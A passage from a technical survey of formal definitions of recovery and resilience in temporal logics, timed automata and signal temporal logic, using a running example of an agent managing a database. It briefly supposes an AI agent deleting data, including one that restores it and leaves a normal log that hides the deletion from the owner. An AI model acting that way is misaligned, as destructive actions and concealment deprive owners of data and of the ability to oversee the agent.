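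### Ways back that depend on somebody else

The six steps in the supply chain may include moves by the environment, and these can be whichever moves lead back, because E requires only that some path exists. The formula is still true if the way back works only when the customers buy from the right shop, or only when an accident does not happen. It is also true if the way back has a probability of one in a billion.

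The main weakness of EFφ as a definition of recoverable is that it can be true even when the party that needs to recover cannot do so on its own. In the PocketOS incident, the way back depended on disaster backups that only Railway could use. EFφ was true in a model that included Railway, but PocketOS could not restore the lost data itself.

Replacing "some path" with "every path" gives AFφ, which has the opposite fault. In the database example, AFφ is false in C, because the agent can leave the setting alone forever, and it is also false in B and L. AFφ therefore doesn't distinguish a misconfiguration that one command can fix from the loss of all data.

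What a designer usually wants to know lies between these two: does the agent have a strategy that reaches φ whatever the environment does? The model must then say who decides what. Suppose that at each step the agent gives a command and the environment selects one of the outcomes that the command allows. All three readings use the same backward computation, and differ only in when they add a state to the set:

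- EFφ adds a state if some outcome of some command is already in the set.
- The strategy version adds it if there is a command whose outcomes are all in the set.
- AFφ adds it if all outcomes of all commands are in the set.

For B, the result depends on whether the backup can expire while the restore is running.

| Is there a return to φ from | C | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| on some path (EFφ) | yes | yes | no |
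| by a strategy, if a restore always succeeds | yes | yes | no |
| by a strategy, if the backup may expire during the restore | yes | no | no |
| on every path (AFφ) | no | no | no |

A strategy exists exactly when EFφ is true if the agent makes every choice, and exactly when AFφ is true if the environment does. Once the designer fixes the agent's policy, only the environment has choices left, so AFφ is again the right test. A state has a winning strategy if AFφ is true there under some policy.

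Plain CTL can express a strategy over a known number of turns. If the agent and the environment move alternately, EX AXφ means that the agent has a move after which every reply leads to φ. Longer contests need a longer alternation of E and A, and this alternation is also what makes such questions hard to compute. (Controllers can go further and be ranked by how many faults their strategies withstand.)

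### Returning to the timetable after a delay

In many systems, the violation is an action that occurs too late. In *Resilience of Timed Systems*, Akshay, Genest and colleagues (2021) ask whether a system returns to its normal timing after one such action. They model systems as timed automata, which have a finite set of locations and clocks that measure elapsed time. Each transition has a guard, such as "at most 4 time units since departure", and may reset some clocks to zero. A fault is a transition that occurs after its guard has expired, by at most a stated amount of time. For simplicity, they allow one fault per run, and say that the definitions adapt easily to several.

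A run is back to normal K steps after the fault if, from that point on, its actions and their exact times match the end of some fault-free run. That fault-free run need not be the one originally planned.

- In a universally resilient system, every continuation after a fault is back to normal within K steps.
- In an existentially resilient system, at least one continuation is.

Their example is a train that needs at most 4 time units between stations and stops for 1 to 2 units at each. It may arrive up to 2 units late. A late train may skip the next station, and then has 6 to 8 units to reach the one after it. Suppose the train departs at time 2 and arrives at 8, which is 2 units late. It departs at 10, skips a station, arrives at 18 and departs at 19. A punctual train could also have departed at 2, arrived at stations at times 6, 12 and 18, and left the last one at 19. The two records are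 identical from the arrival at 18, which is the fourth action after the fault.

The train is therefore existentially resilient for K = 4. It is not universally resilient for any K, because skipping is optional and a train that never skips can stay late for any number of steps. Recovery here means only that the timing is normal again, regardless of what happens to the passengers who were waiting at the skipped station.

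A system can be universally resilient if its normal timing has enough slack. Akshay and colleagues give a loop of two actions, a and b, where b must follow a in less than 7 time units and the next a can occur anywhere in a wide window. In one faulty run, a occurs at 6, b occurs at 13, which is just too late, and a occurs again at 19. A normal run with b at 12 could also have had its next a at 19, so the two runs are indistinguishable one step after the fault. This holds for every delay the fault model allows, so the loop is universally resilient with K = 1.

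Deciding which systems have these properties is hard, and much harder for the universal one.

| Must be back to normal | Actions and times must match | Only the order of actions must match |
|---|---|---|
| every continuation | undecidable | EXPSPACE-complete |
| some continuation | in EXPSPACE, PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or cube. EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount, which can double with each symbol added to the input. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The difficulty of existential resilience with exact times lies somewhere between the two classes.

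Universal resilience is undecidable because an algorithm for it would also decide whether a timed automaton B can produce every timed sequence that another automaton A can, a problem already known to be undecidable. Akshay and colleagues show this by joining the two into one system that behaves like A after a fault and like B otherwise. This system returns to normal after every fault exactly when B can produce every sequence that A can. For automata that reset their clocks only at whole-number times, the problem of comparing A and B is decidable, and universal resilience is EXPSPACE-complete.

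The existential version is easier because it can be settled at the moment of the fault, when the late run and the punctual run it will later join need to share only the total time elapsed. Akshay and colleagues group clock readings into finitely many regions and add a clock that restarts at every whole time unit, so that the regions also track the total time elapsed. An algorithm can then check whether a way back exists from each situation in which a fault may leave the system. Universal resilience depends on the exact times in every continuation, which the regions do not preserve.

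Akshay and colleagues describe existential resilience as the existence of a controller that can guide the system back to normal. This description is accurate if the controller chooses both the transitions and their times. If the weather or the signals also affect when the train arrives, the definition has the same weakness as EFφ. It also requires a way back only directly after the fault. If the driver then makes a poor choice, there may no longer be a way back, as with the wrong system move in Özkan and Würdemann's example.

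### Recovery that leaves no evidence

*Resilience in labeled real-time automata* (Zhang, 2026) studies a simpler kind of timed system and a stricter kind of recovery. A real-time automaton has one clock, which restarts at every transition. In a labeled automaton, an observer sees only some of the events, each as a label that several events may share.

Zhang's definition requires every sufficiently long continuation after a fault to meet two conditions. First, the system must reach a state whose possible future behaviour is also possible from a state on a fault-free run. Second, the two runs must have produced the same labels at the same times up to that point, so that the observer can't tell whether a fault occurred. The number of events this takes may differ between faulty runs, so there is no common K.

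This property is universal because it covers every continuation, but it is decidable for these automata. Zhang shows that an algorithm can verify that a system is not resilient in nondeterministic doubly exponential time (N2EXPTIME). The algorithm may guess the evidence and only has to check it, but for an input of size n the check may take a number of steps such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That is about 4.3 billion steps for n = 5, so the result does not offer a practical tool.

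Zhang considers definitions that require concealment "more reasonable" than those of Akshay and colleagues, but whether they are depends on who is observing. A recovery that reveals nothing is an advantage when the observer is an attacker looking for weak points, but not when it is the owner of the database. An agent that deletes the data, restores it and leaves a normal log would satisfy such a definition, while one whose log shows the deletion would not. Zhang notes that resilience in this sense is roughly the opposite of diagnosability, the property that an observer can always eventually detect a fault.

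### Recovering from n disruptions in limited time

In a 2024 technical report on time-bounded resilience, Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues treat the environment as an adversary with a limited number of moves. A system is (n, a, b)-resilient if it can reach its goal within a + b time units even when the adversary disrupts it up to n times during the first a units. The last b units are for recovery.

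The definition is recursive. With n = 0, the system needs a plan that reaches the goal in time and never enters a critical state, one the designer has ruled out. With n disruptions, it also needs a new plan for every disruption that could occur at any point of the original plan in the first a time units. Each new plan must start from that point and cope with n − 1 further disruptions in the time left. Ban Kirigin and colleagues regard this replanning as the difference between resilience and robustness.

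In the paper's example, a researcher at Frankfurt airport has to reach Dubrovnik before the main event of a conference. The adversary can delay a flight by 30 minutes or move the event. Missing the event is a critical state. So the definition requires that the goal stay reachable and, unlike AG EFφ, also restricts what may happen on the way there.

The complexity follows from the quantifiers in the definition. With n = 0, the question is whether there is a plan that passes a check running in time polynomial in the size of the input, so the problem is in NP. With n = 1, the question is whether there is a plan such that for every disruption there is a new plan that passes such a check. Each further disruption adds another "for every" and "there is", so n disruptions give 2n + 1 alternating quantifiers. Problems of this form make up the class Σᴾ₂ₙ₊₁, one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most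 computer scientists believe that each level is harder than the one below, though nobody has proved it.

Ban Kirigin and colleagues prove that (n, a, b)-resilience is complete for this class when only a limited number of events fit into one time unit and critical states are easy to recognise. They show that it is as hard as any problem in the class by encoding a two-player game on a logical formula. One player sets some variables to true or false, trying to make the formula true, and the opponent sets the rest, trying to make it false. The system's moves represent the first player's choices and the disruptions represent the opponent's, so a resilient plan is a winning strategy for the first player.

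Suppose the disruptions to the database are a misconfiguration, a deletion and the loss of the backup, and each repair takes one time unit and succeeds unless a disruption comes first. Also suppose the goal is for φ to hold at time a + b, with b at least 1. From C, the agent can cope with one disruption, because after correcting the setting it still has a backup to restore if a deletion follows. From B, it can cope with none, because the adversary can destroy the backup before the restore. EFφ is true in both states, so only the number of disruptions the agent can cope with shows that B is one disruption away from L.

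## Recovery deadlines in signal temporal logic

For cars, drones and other physical machines, the condition that should hold usually depends on measurements, such as a drone's height or a battery's charge. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic defined in 2004, extends temporal logic to such measurements. In STL, a run is a signal, which gives one or more real numbers for each moment. The basic conditions compare a number with a threshold, as in "the distance to the nearest building is at least 1.5 metres". The temporal operators have time intervals, so F[0,5] φ means that φ holds at some moment in the next 5 time units, and G[0,5] φ means that φ holds throughout those 5 units.

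An STL formula also has a numerical value, its robustness, which measures how far the signal is from changing the verdict. Suppose a drone must always stay at least 1.5 metres from any building. If its closest approach is 1.7 metres, the robustness is 0.2, and if it is 1.4 metres, the robustness is −0.1. "Always" takes the value at the worst moment, so robustness measures how severe the violation was but not how long it lasted. A drone that comes within 1.4 metres for a tenth of a second has the same robustness as one that hovers there for an hour.

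### A deadline and a minimum duration

Chen and colleagues, whose lane-keeping example opened the discussion of recovery, measure time instead. Their resiliency formula is

R(α,β)(φ) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

If the formula is evaluated at the start of a violation, it requires φ to return within α time units (recoverability) and then hold for β time units (durability). The interval [0,β) excludes its end point, so φ may fail again exactly β time units after the recovery. Time in the paper advances in whole steps, so with β = 2, φ must hold at the moment of recovery and at the next step. If φ already holds when the formula is evaluated, the recovery time is 0 and φ only has to hold for β time units.

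The stability template with time limits, F[0,α] G[0,β) φ, is almost the same as R(α,β)(φ), but the two can differ when φ returns, fails again and returns a second time. Suppose α = 3, β = 2, and φ is false at step 0, true at step 1, false at step 2 and true from step 3 on. The run satisfies the stability template because the second recovery starts within three steps and lasts. It does not satisfy R(3,2)(φ), because the "until" in R requires φ to be false at every step before the recovery that counts. Only the first recovery can meet that condition, and it lasted one step instead of the required two.

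Chen and colleagues reject the stability template because they want to score each recovery by its speed and duration, and a formula that several recoveries can satisfy doesn't determine which one to score. This is a reason to prefer R for measurement, but it doesn't show that the run in the example was unacceptable. An operator who only needs the system to be working permanently within three steps would accept that run.

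### Scoring a recovery with two numbers

The score of R(α,β)(φ) at a given moment is a pair:

(α − recovery time, durability − β)

The first number is how long before the deadline φ returns, and the second is how much longer than β it then holds. Negative numbers mean that the recovery was too late or too short, respectively. If φ never returns, the recovery time is the time until the end of the record, and the durability is 0.

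Chen and colleagues compare pairs by sign first. Each positive number counts as 1, each negative number as −1 and each zero as 0, and the pair with the higher total ranks higher. If the totals are equal, they use the usual rule, Pareto dominance, which ranks one pair above another only if it is at least as good in both numbers and better in one. Pareto dominance alone can't rank (1,1) against (−2,3), because the first recovery was faster and the second lasted longer. Comparing signs ranks (1,1) higher, because it meets both bounds and has a total of 2, while (−2,3) misses the deadline by two time units and has a total of 0.

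Because of how zero is treated, a pair that satisfies the formula can, oddly, rank no higher than one that doesn't. For example, (0,0) satisfies the formula because φ returned exactly at the deadline and lasted exactly β, but its total is 0, so it ranks no higher than (−2,3).

Larger formulas combine the scores of their parts. "Or" and "eventually" keep the best pairs, while "and" and "always" keep the worst. When neither of two pairs ranks higher, the score includes both, so a compound formula's score is a set of pairs. For example, if one part of an "or" scores (2,5) and the other (3,3), the result contains both pairs. Choosing between them would require deciding whether speed or duration matters more, and Chen and colleagues leave that decision to the user.

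They prove that a formula is true if its pairs rank above (0,0) and false if they rank below it. A pair with one positive and one negative number does not determine whether a formula is true. For R, such a pair means that one bound was not met, so R is false. But negation reverses both signs, so if R is false with the score (−2,3), then ¬R is true with the score (2,−3).

### The four database traces

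We score the four traces from the database example with α = β = 2, starting at the first violation (position 1) and assuming each record ends at position 10.

| Trace | Recovery time | Durability | Score | R(2,2)(φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 = N C N N … | 1 | 8 | (1, 6) | true |
| T2 = N B B B N N … | 3 | 6 | (−1, 4) | false |
| T3 = N C C C … | none (9 steps to the end) | 0 | (−7, −2) | false |
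| T4 = N B L L … | none (9 steps to the end) | 0 | (−7, −2) | false |

Unlike the deadline template, the score distinguishes a late recovery from no recovery. T2 recovers one step late and ranks above T3 and T4. A user who sees (−1, 4) knows that the restored backup arrived slightly late and that the service then stayed up.

T3 and T4 get the same score, as they must under any linear-time specification that records only φ. Recovery here means that the run actually returns, not that it could have. The −7 depends on when the recording stopped. It would be −17 if the record ended at position 20, and 0 if it ended at position 3, as though the service had returned exactly at the deadline. In the second case, only the durability of −2, the lowest possible, would show that the service hadn't returned.

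Unlike robustness, the score does not measure how severe a violation was. A drone that scrapes a wall for one second gets the same score as one that passes 1.4 metres from it for one second, if both then keep the required distance for equally long.

### A drone that delivers packages

Chen and colleagues tested the score in two simulations. In the first, a quadrotor drone delivers packages to two rooftops. The simulation runs for 130 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds, and α and β are both 4 seconds. The load makes the drone spiral as it climbs, so it repeatedly comes too close to a building.

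Each of four rules was scored twice, once with R applied to the whole rule, including its temporal operators, and once with R applied only to the basic condition, leaving the temporal operators outside, as in G R(4,4)(φ).

| Rule | R applied to the whole rule | R applied to the basic condition |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay at or below 120 m | (4, 126) | (4, −4) |
| Within 43 s, begin a 1 s hover within 1 m of the first target | (0.1, 45.5) | (3.95, −3.5), (4, −3.55) |
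| Within 65 s, begin a 3 s hover within 1 m of the second target | (−0.2, 65.05) | (3.95, −1.35), (4, −1.4), (−0.2, 3.05) |
| Always stay at least 1.5 m from the nearest building | (−73.3, 48.7) | (−0.25, 5.8), (4, −4) |

In the middle column, the recovery time is how late the delivery was. The rule for the second delivery is false at time 0, because the drone doesn't begin its hover within 65 seconds. The rule becomes true at 4.2 seconds, because the hover begins 65 seconds later, at 69.2 seconds. The recovery time is therefore 4.2 seconds, which exceeds α by 0.2 seconds. The first delivery was 3.9 seconds late, just within α.

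Scoring an "always" rule as a whole can count several short recoveries as one long failure. The distance rule, "always at least 1.5 metres", can't become true until the last violation ends at 77.3 seconds, so it scores −73.3 despite the shorter recoveries before then.

The right-hand column gives more detail about individual episodes. The three pairs for the second delivery show that the drone came within a metre of the target at 61.55 seconds, drifted away after 2.65 seconds, came back at 69.2 seconds and then stayed for 7.05 seconds. For the distance rule, the pair (−0.25, 5.8) describes a violation that began at 8.4 seconds and lasted 4.25 seconds, a quarter of a second too long, followed by 9.8 seconds in which the drone kept its distance.

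### A flock that breaks up and re-forms

The second simulation has 30 agents that move as a flock for 500 seconds, each following simple rules about its neighbours. Random displacements of up to 20 metres disturb 20 of the agents during three 50-second periods, which begin at 100, 250 and 400 seconds. One condition requires a flock formation, measured by a cost that depends on the distances between agents. The other requires the flock to be in one piece, with neighbours less than 25 metres apart. From any moment, each condition must hold again within 60 seconds. Both α and β are 30 seconds.

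With R applied to the whole rule, the scores are (−239.4, 200.6) for formation and (−239.3, 200.7) for staying in one piece. Both rules become true only after about 269 seconds because, just before then, the second disturbance was still going to keep the flock apart for more than another 60 seconds.

Chen and colleagues apply R to the basic conditions and report four pairs for formation: (−42.1, 17.8), (−19, 13.4), (−21.8, 15.3) and (30, −30). For staying in one piece, they report (−42.7, 17.2) and (30, −30). They conclude that the flock is resilient to repeated random disturbances. The flock re-formed every time, but in the episodes with a negative first value, it missed their 30-second deadline by 19 to 42.7 seconds.

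Part of the delay arises because the clock starts before the disturbance ends. The first three formation pairs start at 130.4, 280.4 and 402.9 seconds, while disturbances were still displacing agents. Self-stabilization counts recovery time from the end of a disturbance. By that measure, the flock re-formed after 52.5, 29.4 and 4.7 seconds, and only the first exceeds 30 seconds. R has no term for the disturbance, so a user who wants to count from its end has to add the disturbance to the formula.

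All these scores describe recorded runs and don't prove anything about other flights or flocks. Computing them took 8 to 27 seconds for the drone, but almost five minutes for each of the flock's nested formulas.

### Why "always R" does not cover each recovery

A single R constrains only the first recovery. To cover later ones, Chen and colleagues suggest G R(α,β)(φ). When β ≥ 2, this formula is much stronger than enforcing the requirement for each recovery episode, which is how they say it can be understood.

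"Always" evaluates R at every moment, including those when φ holds, and at those moments R requires φ to keep holding for β. At the last moment before a new violation, φ holds but fails one step later, so its durability is 1. If β is at least 2, R is false at that moment, no matter how quickly the system repairs the violation.

T1 is the clearest case. At position 0 the service works, and at position 1 it is misconfigured, so R(2,2)(φ) scores (2, −1) at position 0 and G R(2,2)(φ) is false. The repair at position 2 can't change that. Once φ holds, G R never allows it to fail again. On infinite traces, the formula is therefore equivalent to

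¬φ U[0,α] Gφ,

which allows one violation at the very start, of limited length, and none afterwards. The exact value of β no longer matters. If φ holds at the start, G R is equivalent to plain Gφ, the formula that R was meant to improve on. With β = 1 the problem disappears, but so does the durability requirement, and G R becomes the deadline template.

One of the paper's examples shows this effect. It scores a signal with G R for α = 1 and β = 2, and the result is the set {(−1, 2), (1, −1), (−2, 3)}, with the pairs taken at times 0, 5 and 13. The first and third pairs describe real recoveries, which took two and three steps. The second pair describes time 5, when φ holds and there is nothing to recover from. Its second entry is negative only because φ fails at time 6.

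A related effect occurs at the end of a record. The drone never exceeds 120 metres, so it always meets its height rule, yet the nested formula scores (4, −4). That pair comes from the last moment of the run, when the recovery time is 0 and no time remains in which φ could hold. Under the paper's definitions, the last moment always scores (α, −β), whether φ is true or false there. This explains the (30, −30) in both of the flock's results and the second (4, −4) in the drone's. The drone violated the distance rule repeatedly, so that rule also has last good moments, which score (4, −3.95). The end-of-record pair ranks just below them and therefore excludes them from the result.

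A formula that does cover each recovery evaluates R only during violations:

G(¬φ → R(α,β)(φ)).

The table compares it with G R on the four traces and on a run that repeats N N C forever.

| Formula | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | N N C N N C … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G R(2,2)(φ) | false | false | false | false | false |
| G(¬φ → R(2,2)(φ)) | true | false | false | false | true |
| G(¬φ → R(3,2)(φ)) | true | true | false | false | true |

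The corrected formula adds a minimum duration to the deadline template, so it rejects the run that alternates N C N C forever. It still allows the service to be down half the time. With α = β = 2, for example, the service may alternate forever between two steps down and two steps up.

Chen and colleagues' language can already express the correction. R(0,1)(φ) is equivalent to φ, so ¬φ → R(α,β)(φ) is the same as R(0,1)(φ) ∨ R(α,β)(φ). This formula has the correct truth values but not the correct score. At position 0 of T1, its two parts score (0,0) and (2, −1). Neither pair ranks higher, so the result keeps both, including the misleading one. Scoring R only at the first moment of each violation avoids the problem.

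### Choosing actions by their recovery score

The same group then used the score to control a system in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022). At each step, their controller, ResilienC, computes the best achievable pairs over a fixed planning horizon, selects one and carries out only the first action of the corresponding plan.

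ResilienC requires a world model in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action. It translates the planning problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One variable for each step records whether φ holds. Other variables count the recovery time, working backward from the end of the plan. The recovery time at a step is 0 if φ holds there, and otherwise one more than the recovery time at the next step. A similar pair of counters gives the durability.

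To find all the best pairs, the program first maximizes durability with almost no limit on recovery time. It then repeats the maximization, each time requiring a faster recovery than the last one found, until no faster recovery is possible. This takes at most H rounds for a horizon of H steps. A final comparison by the sign rule removes any pair that ranks below another.

In a lane-keeping test, a simulated car starts outside its lane and should return within 1.8 seconds, then stay in the lane for 2.5 seconds. ResilienC found three best plans.

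| Back in the lane after | Stays there for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 4.0 s, the rest of the plan | (−0.2, 1.5) |
| 1.7 s | 0.3 s | (0.1, −2.2) |
| 1.6 s | 0.2 s | (0.2, −2.3) |

The fast plans steer so sharply that the car overshoots and leaves the lane again. No plan meets both bounds, so all three have a sign total of 0 and the ordering ranks them as equally resilient. Most drivers would consider the first plan more resilient, because it misses the deadline by only a fifth of a second and then keeps the car in its lane. Under the other two, the car stays in the lane only briefly.

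The choice therefore depends on a separate selection rule, and Chen and colleagues compare four. Over a full run, the rule that prioritises fast recovery ended with (0.3, −2.1). The rule that prioritises durability and the rule that selects the plan closest to the ideal score both ended with (−0.2, 1.5). The fourth rule, which prioritises whichever goal is harder to achieve, ended with (0, −1.9). Each decision took 78 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for steps of a tenth of a second.

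In a second test, two battery-powered robots must deliver packages to two regions before a series of deadlines. If one robot charges its battery first, all the requirements begin to hold after 29 steps and continue to hold for 24. If it skips charging, they begin to hold after 16 steps but only for 15, because the battery then runs low. The controller took 11.5 seconds on average to make a decision in this test, over a hundred times the length of a step. Chen and colleagues propose training a neural network to imitate the controller, and they expect the network to be orders of magnitude faster. The network would only approximate the exact optimization, so it could select a worse plan.

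ResilienC optimizes only the first recovery in each plan. After the first durable stretch ends, nothing in the plan affects the score. Suppose an agent looks after the database and compares two plans, both starting in C:

- C N N N C N N …, a repaired misconfiguration followed by another that somebody also repairs.
- C N N N B L L …, a repaired misconfiguration followed by the loss of all data.

With α = β = 2, both plans score (1, 1). The controller replans at every step, so it may detect the danger later, but its objective does not rank the second plan below the first. A designer can rule out the second plan by adding G¬lost.

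### Recovery measured in distance

In *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace time with distance. Their model is a map of places joined by routes, and φ is true at some places and false at others. The formula S(d₁,d₂)(φ) requires a route of length at most d₁ to a place where φ holds, and from there a route of length at least d₂ along which φ holds everywhere. The paper calls the second requirement persistency.

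The introductory example is a solar-powered rover that has enough charge for 9 kilometres and is in a place where the sunlight is too weak to recharge it. With d₁ = 9 and d₂ = 12, the rover has two best options. It can travel 7 kilometres to a charging place and then 17 more between charging places, for a score of (2, 5), or travel 8 kilometres and then 27, for a score of (1, 15).

Like EFφ and unlike R, this formula requires a suitable route to exist but doesn't require the rover to take it. Zhang and colleagues plan to examine a stricter version in which φ must persist along every route from the recovery point. Nothing in the model changes over time, so "recovery" means moving to a place where φ holds, and φ still fails at the place the rover left.

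Like "always R", "everywhere S" can fail when there is nothing to recover from. Zhang and colleagues evaluate it for all places within 5 kilometres of the rover's starting point and get (9, −12). That pair comes from a place with no charging place next to it, where the formula fails even though the rover can charge there immediately.

One of two case studies applies the formula to a model of ten microgrids, small local power networks that can send each other electricity. Here φ means that a microgrid's supply covers its demand. With d₁ = 1,000 and d₂ = 2,000, one microgrid scores (−349.47, 6,555.60). The recovery point on its best route is about 1,349 units away, more than the 1,000 allowed, though the supply beyond that point is ample.

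The other uses the locations of bike-sharing stations in Melbourne, where φ means that a station has bikes. With the same bounds in metres, most stations pass. One station is about 744 metres from the next one with bikes, where a route of about 5.9 kilometres between stocked stations begins. But Zhang and colleagues marked a random half of the stations as empty, so the result describes how closely the stations are spaced, not how often they run out of bikes.

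Persistency and durability both require φ to hold without interruption for some period. Zhang and colleagues mention another logic, Cumulative-Time STL, which instead adds up the total time a condition holds. A limit on total downtime would rule out the run in which φ is false half the time.

### Resilience as the largest tolerable disturbance

Other researchers use "resilience" for a different quantity. In Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, it is the largest disturbance under which a system is still certain to satisfy its STL formula. For a starting state x₀ and a formula ψ,

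g(x₀) = the largest ε such that every run from x₀ satisfies ψ when the disturbance never exceeds ε.

(Strictly, it is the least upper bound of such ε.) If the system fails even without a disturbance, g is 0. According to Zhang and colleagues, Saoud and others had given a similar definition for LTL.

Suppose a heating system's temperature error x shrinks by itself but a disturbance d pushes it away from zero, so that dx/dt = −x + d. If x starts at 0, a disturbance of at most ε produces an error of at most ε(1 − e⁻ᵗ) after time t. If ψ requires the error never to exceed 1 degree, the system tolerates any ε up to 1, and more if the run is short. For larger systems, Das and colleagues bound how far a disturbance can push each part of the state, then use these bounds to compute a lower bound on g.

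Of the two kinds of resilience, R scores how one run recovered, whatever caused the violation, while g describes a whole model and covers every disturbance up to a certain size. With ψ = Gφ, g contains no information about recovery. For example, two heating systems can both tolerate disturbances up to 1, but after a larger one, the first can drift back within a minute while the second burns out.

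The measures can be combined by choosing a ψ that allows violations. If ψ is the deadline template, g is the largest disturbance from which the system is certain to return by the deadline.

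## Robust linear temporal logic: five degrees of violation

To score recovery in signal temporal logic, a designer has to choose a deadline and a minimum duration. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) introduced a logic, rLTL, that requires neither. It grades each trace by how badly the trace violates an ordinary LTL formula.

The grade of Gφ is a string of four bits giving the ordinary truth values of Gφ, FGφ, GFφ and Fφ, in that order. Each formula implies the next, so a 1 never comes before a 0, and only five strings are possible.

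| Value of Gφ | φ holds | Runs of the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | always | N N N … |
| 0111 | from some point on, but not always | T1, T2 |
| 0011 | infinitely often, but also fails infinitely often | N C N C … |
| 0001 | at least once, but only finitely often | T3, T4 |
| 0000 | never | C C C …, started in C |

Only 1111 counts as true. The other four are degrees of false, from the mildest to the worst.

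Plain Gφ is false on all four test traces, but the robust value separates the two that recover from the two that don't. It also partly reflects durability, since it ranks the alternating run below T1 and T2. However, each digit of that value is the truth value of an LTL formula, and Tabuada and Neider prove that rLTL as a whole can express exactly what LTL can. No LTL formula over φ distinguishes T3 from T4, so they must receive the same robust value.

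### Why five values

Tabuada and Neider first motivate the five cases intuitively (for example, finitely many failures are better than infinitely many). They then ask in what sense the cases are canonical and give two arguments.

The first treats Gφ as a counting problem, since its truth depends only on how often φ fails, not on when. Reordering the positions of a trace doesn't change the count, so every trace can be rearranged into one of three shapes: finitely many failures, possibly none, and then φ forever; endless alternation; or finitely many successes, possibly none, and then ¬φ forever. The truth of a formula that uses only G and F doesn't depend on how many times a state is repeated in a row, so after the rearrangement such formulas can distinguish no failures from some, but not one failure from seven. The same is true of successes, so the first and last shapes each split in two,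 which gives five cases.

The argument depends on leaving out the operator X. The formula G(¬φ → XGφ) requires φ to fail at most once, so it too depends only on the number of failures. It is true on T1 and false on T2, so five values are not the finest possible grading in full LTL.

For the full logic, Tabuada and Neider rely on a standard classification of properties by how many prefixes of a trace pass a test, which here is whether the prefix ends in a state where φ holds. A safety property requires every prefix to pass, a persistence property all but finitely many, a response property infinitely many, and a guarantee property at least one. Each of the four digits records whether the trace meets one of these requirements. The values therefore follow an established hierarchy, but this doesn't show that a designer should care about these distinctions more than about others, such as the length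 of an outage.

### What the values leave out

T1 is repaired after one step and T2 after three, and both get 0111. A run that stays in B for a million steps before somebody restores the backup also gets 0111. *Being Correct Is Not Enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that rLTL distinguishes only between zero, finitely many and infinitely many violations.

The ranking can therefore be perverse. A service that fails for one second every year, forever, scores 0011, while one that is down for its first thousand years and then works forever scores 0111, which is better. The number of broken requirements doesn't affect the score either. A conjunction takes the lowest value among its parts, so ten guarantees that each fail finitely often score the same together as one such guarantee alone.

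A designer can recover some of the lost detail by grading the deadline template instead of Gφ. The run either meets or misses the deadline at each position, and the robust "always" grades how often the run meets it.

| Formula | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gφ | 0111 | 0111 | 0001 | 0001 |
| G(¬φ → F≤2 φ) | 1111 | 0111 | 0001 | 0001 |
| G(¬φ → Fφ) | 1111 | 1111 | 0001 | 0001 |

T2 and T3 both fail the deadline template in ordinary LTL, but robust LTL ranks T2 above T3 because T2 misses the deadline only at position 1. However, someone must again choose k, and a recovery one step late still scores the same as one a million steps late.

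### How an assumption excuses a violation

Tabuada and Neider designed the five values mainly for specifications of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system keeps its guarantee". In LTL, such an implication is true whenever the assumption is false. Suppose the database agent's specification is Ga → Gφ, where a means that the storage connection is up. If the connection drops for one step, Ga is false, and the agent satisfies the specification no matter what it does afterwards, including deleting everything.

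A robust implication has the value 1111 if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's. Otherwise, it has the guarantee's value.

| Value of Ga | For 1111, φ must hold | Result on T1 or T2 | Result on T3 or T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | always | 0111 | 0001 |
| 0111 | from some point on | 1111 | 0001 |
| 0011 | infinitely often | 1111 | 0001 |
| 0001 | at least once | 1111 | 1111 |
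| 0000 | (no requirement) | 1111 | 1111 |

In the second row, the connection drops now and then but eventually stays up. The specification therefore allows the temporary outages in T1 and T2, but not the permanent ones in T3 and T4. In the first row, the connection never fails, so T1 violates the specification, but the value 0111 still shows that the service eventually worked for good.

The comparison ignores timing, so a violation that counts as small in rLTL can still last a long time. If a connection drops for one step at the start of the run, that is enough to permit an outage of a million steps that begins ten years later, because both are finite.

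Tabuada and Neider also state that the first digit always agrees with the ordinary LTL verdict. Mascle, Neider and colleagues correct this in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, showing that it holds only for formulas without implications. In the second row, LTL counts the implication as true on T3 because the assumption failed, while the robust value is 0001. Rewriting the implication as ¬Ga ∨ Gφ restores the agreement, but a single dropped connection then excuses any violation of Gφ again, because the negation of any value below 1111 in rLTL is 1111.

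### Finitely many faults, finitely many failures

The property in the second row of the table was a goal of automatic synthesis before rLTL existed. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, call a system robust if finitely many violations of the environment assumptions lead to only finitely many violations of the system guarantees. They took the definition from a 2009 paper and built it into RATSY, a tool that constructs systems from specifications.

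Their example is an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. It must answer each request with a grant at the next step and never grant both clients access at once. The assumption is that the clients never make requests simultaneously. An ordinary synthesis tool may produce an arbiter that never grants anything again after the clients make simultaneous requests once. This still satisfies the specification, because the assumption failed. The robust arbiter drops one of the two requests, grants the other and continues normally.

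RATSY adds two flags to the model to rule out the first arbiter. One turns false at each step where the environment breaks a safety assumption, and the other at each step where the system breaks a safety guarantee. The synthesized system may let the second flag be false infinitely often only if the first flag is also false infinitely often.

The requirement is short, but adding it made the generated circuit descriptions much longer and synthesis much slower. For two clients, the description grew from 85 to 501 lines. For ten clients, it grew from 1,072 to 90,215 lines, and synthesis time rose from 0.81 seconds to almost an hour. For fifteen clients, synthesis time rose from 3.3 seconds to more than seven hours. In simulations, the robust systems usually made at most one error before they recovered from an environment error. The definition doesn't limit the number of errors, so a system that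 made a million before recovering would also satisfy it.

### Does branching time help?

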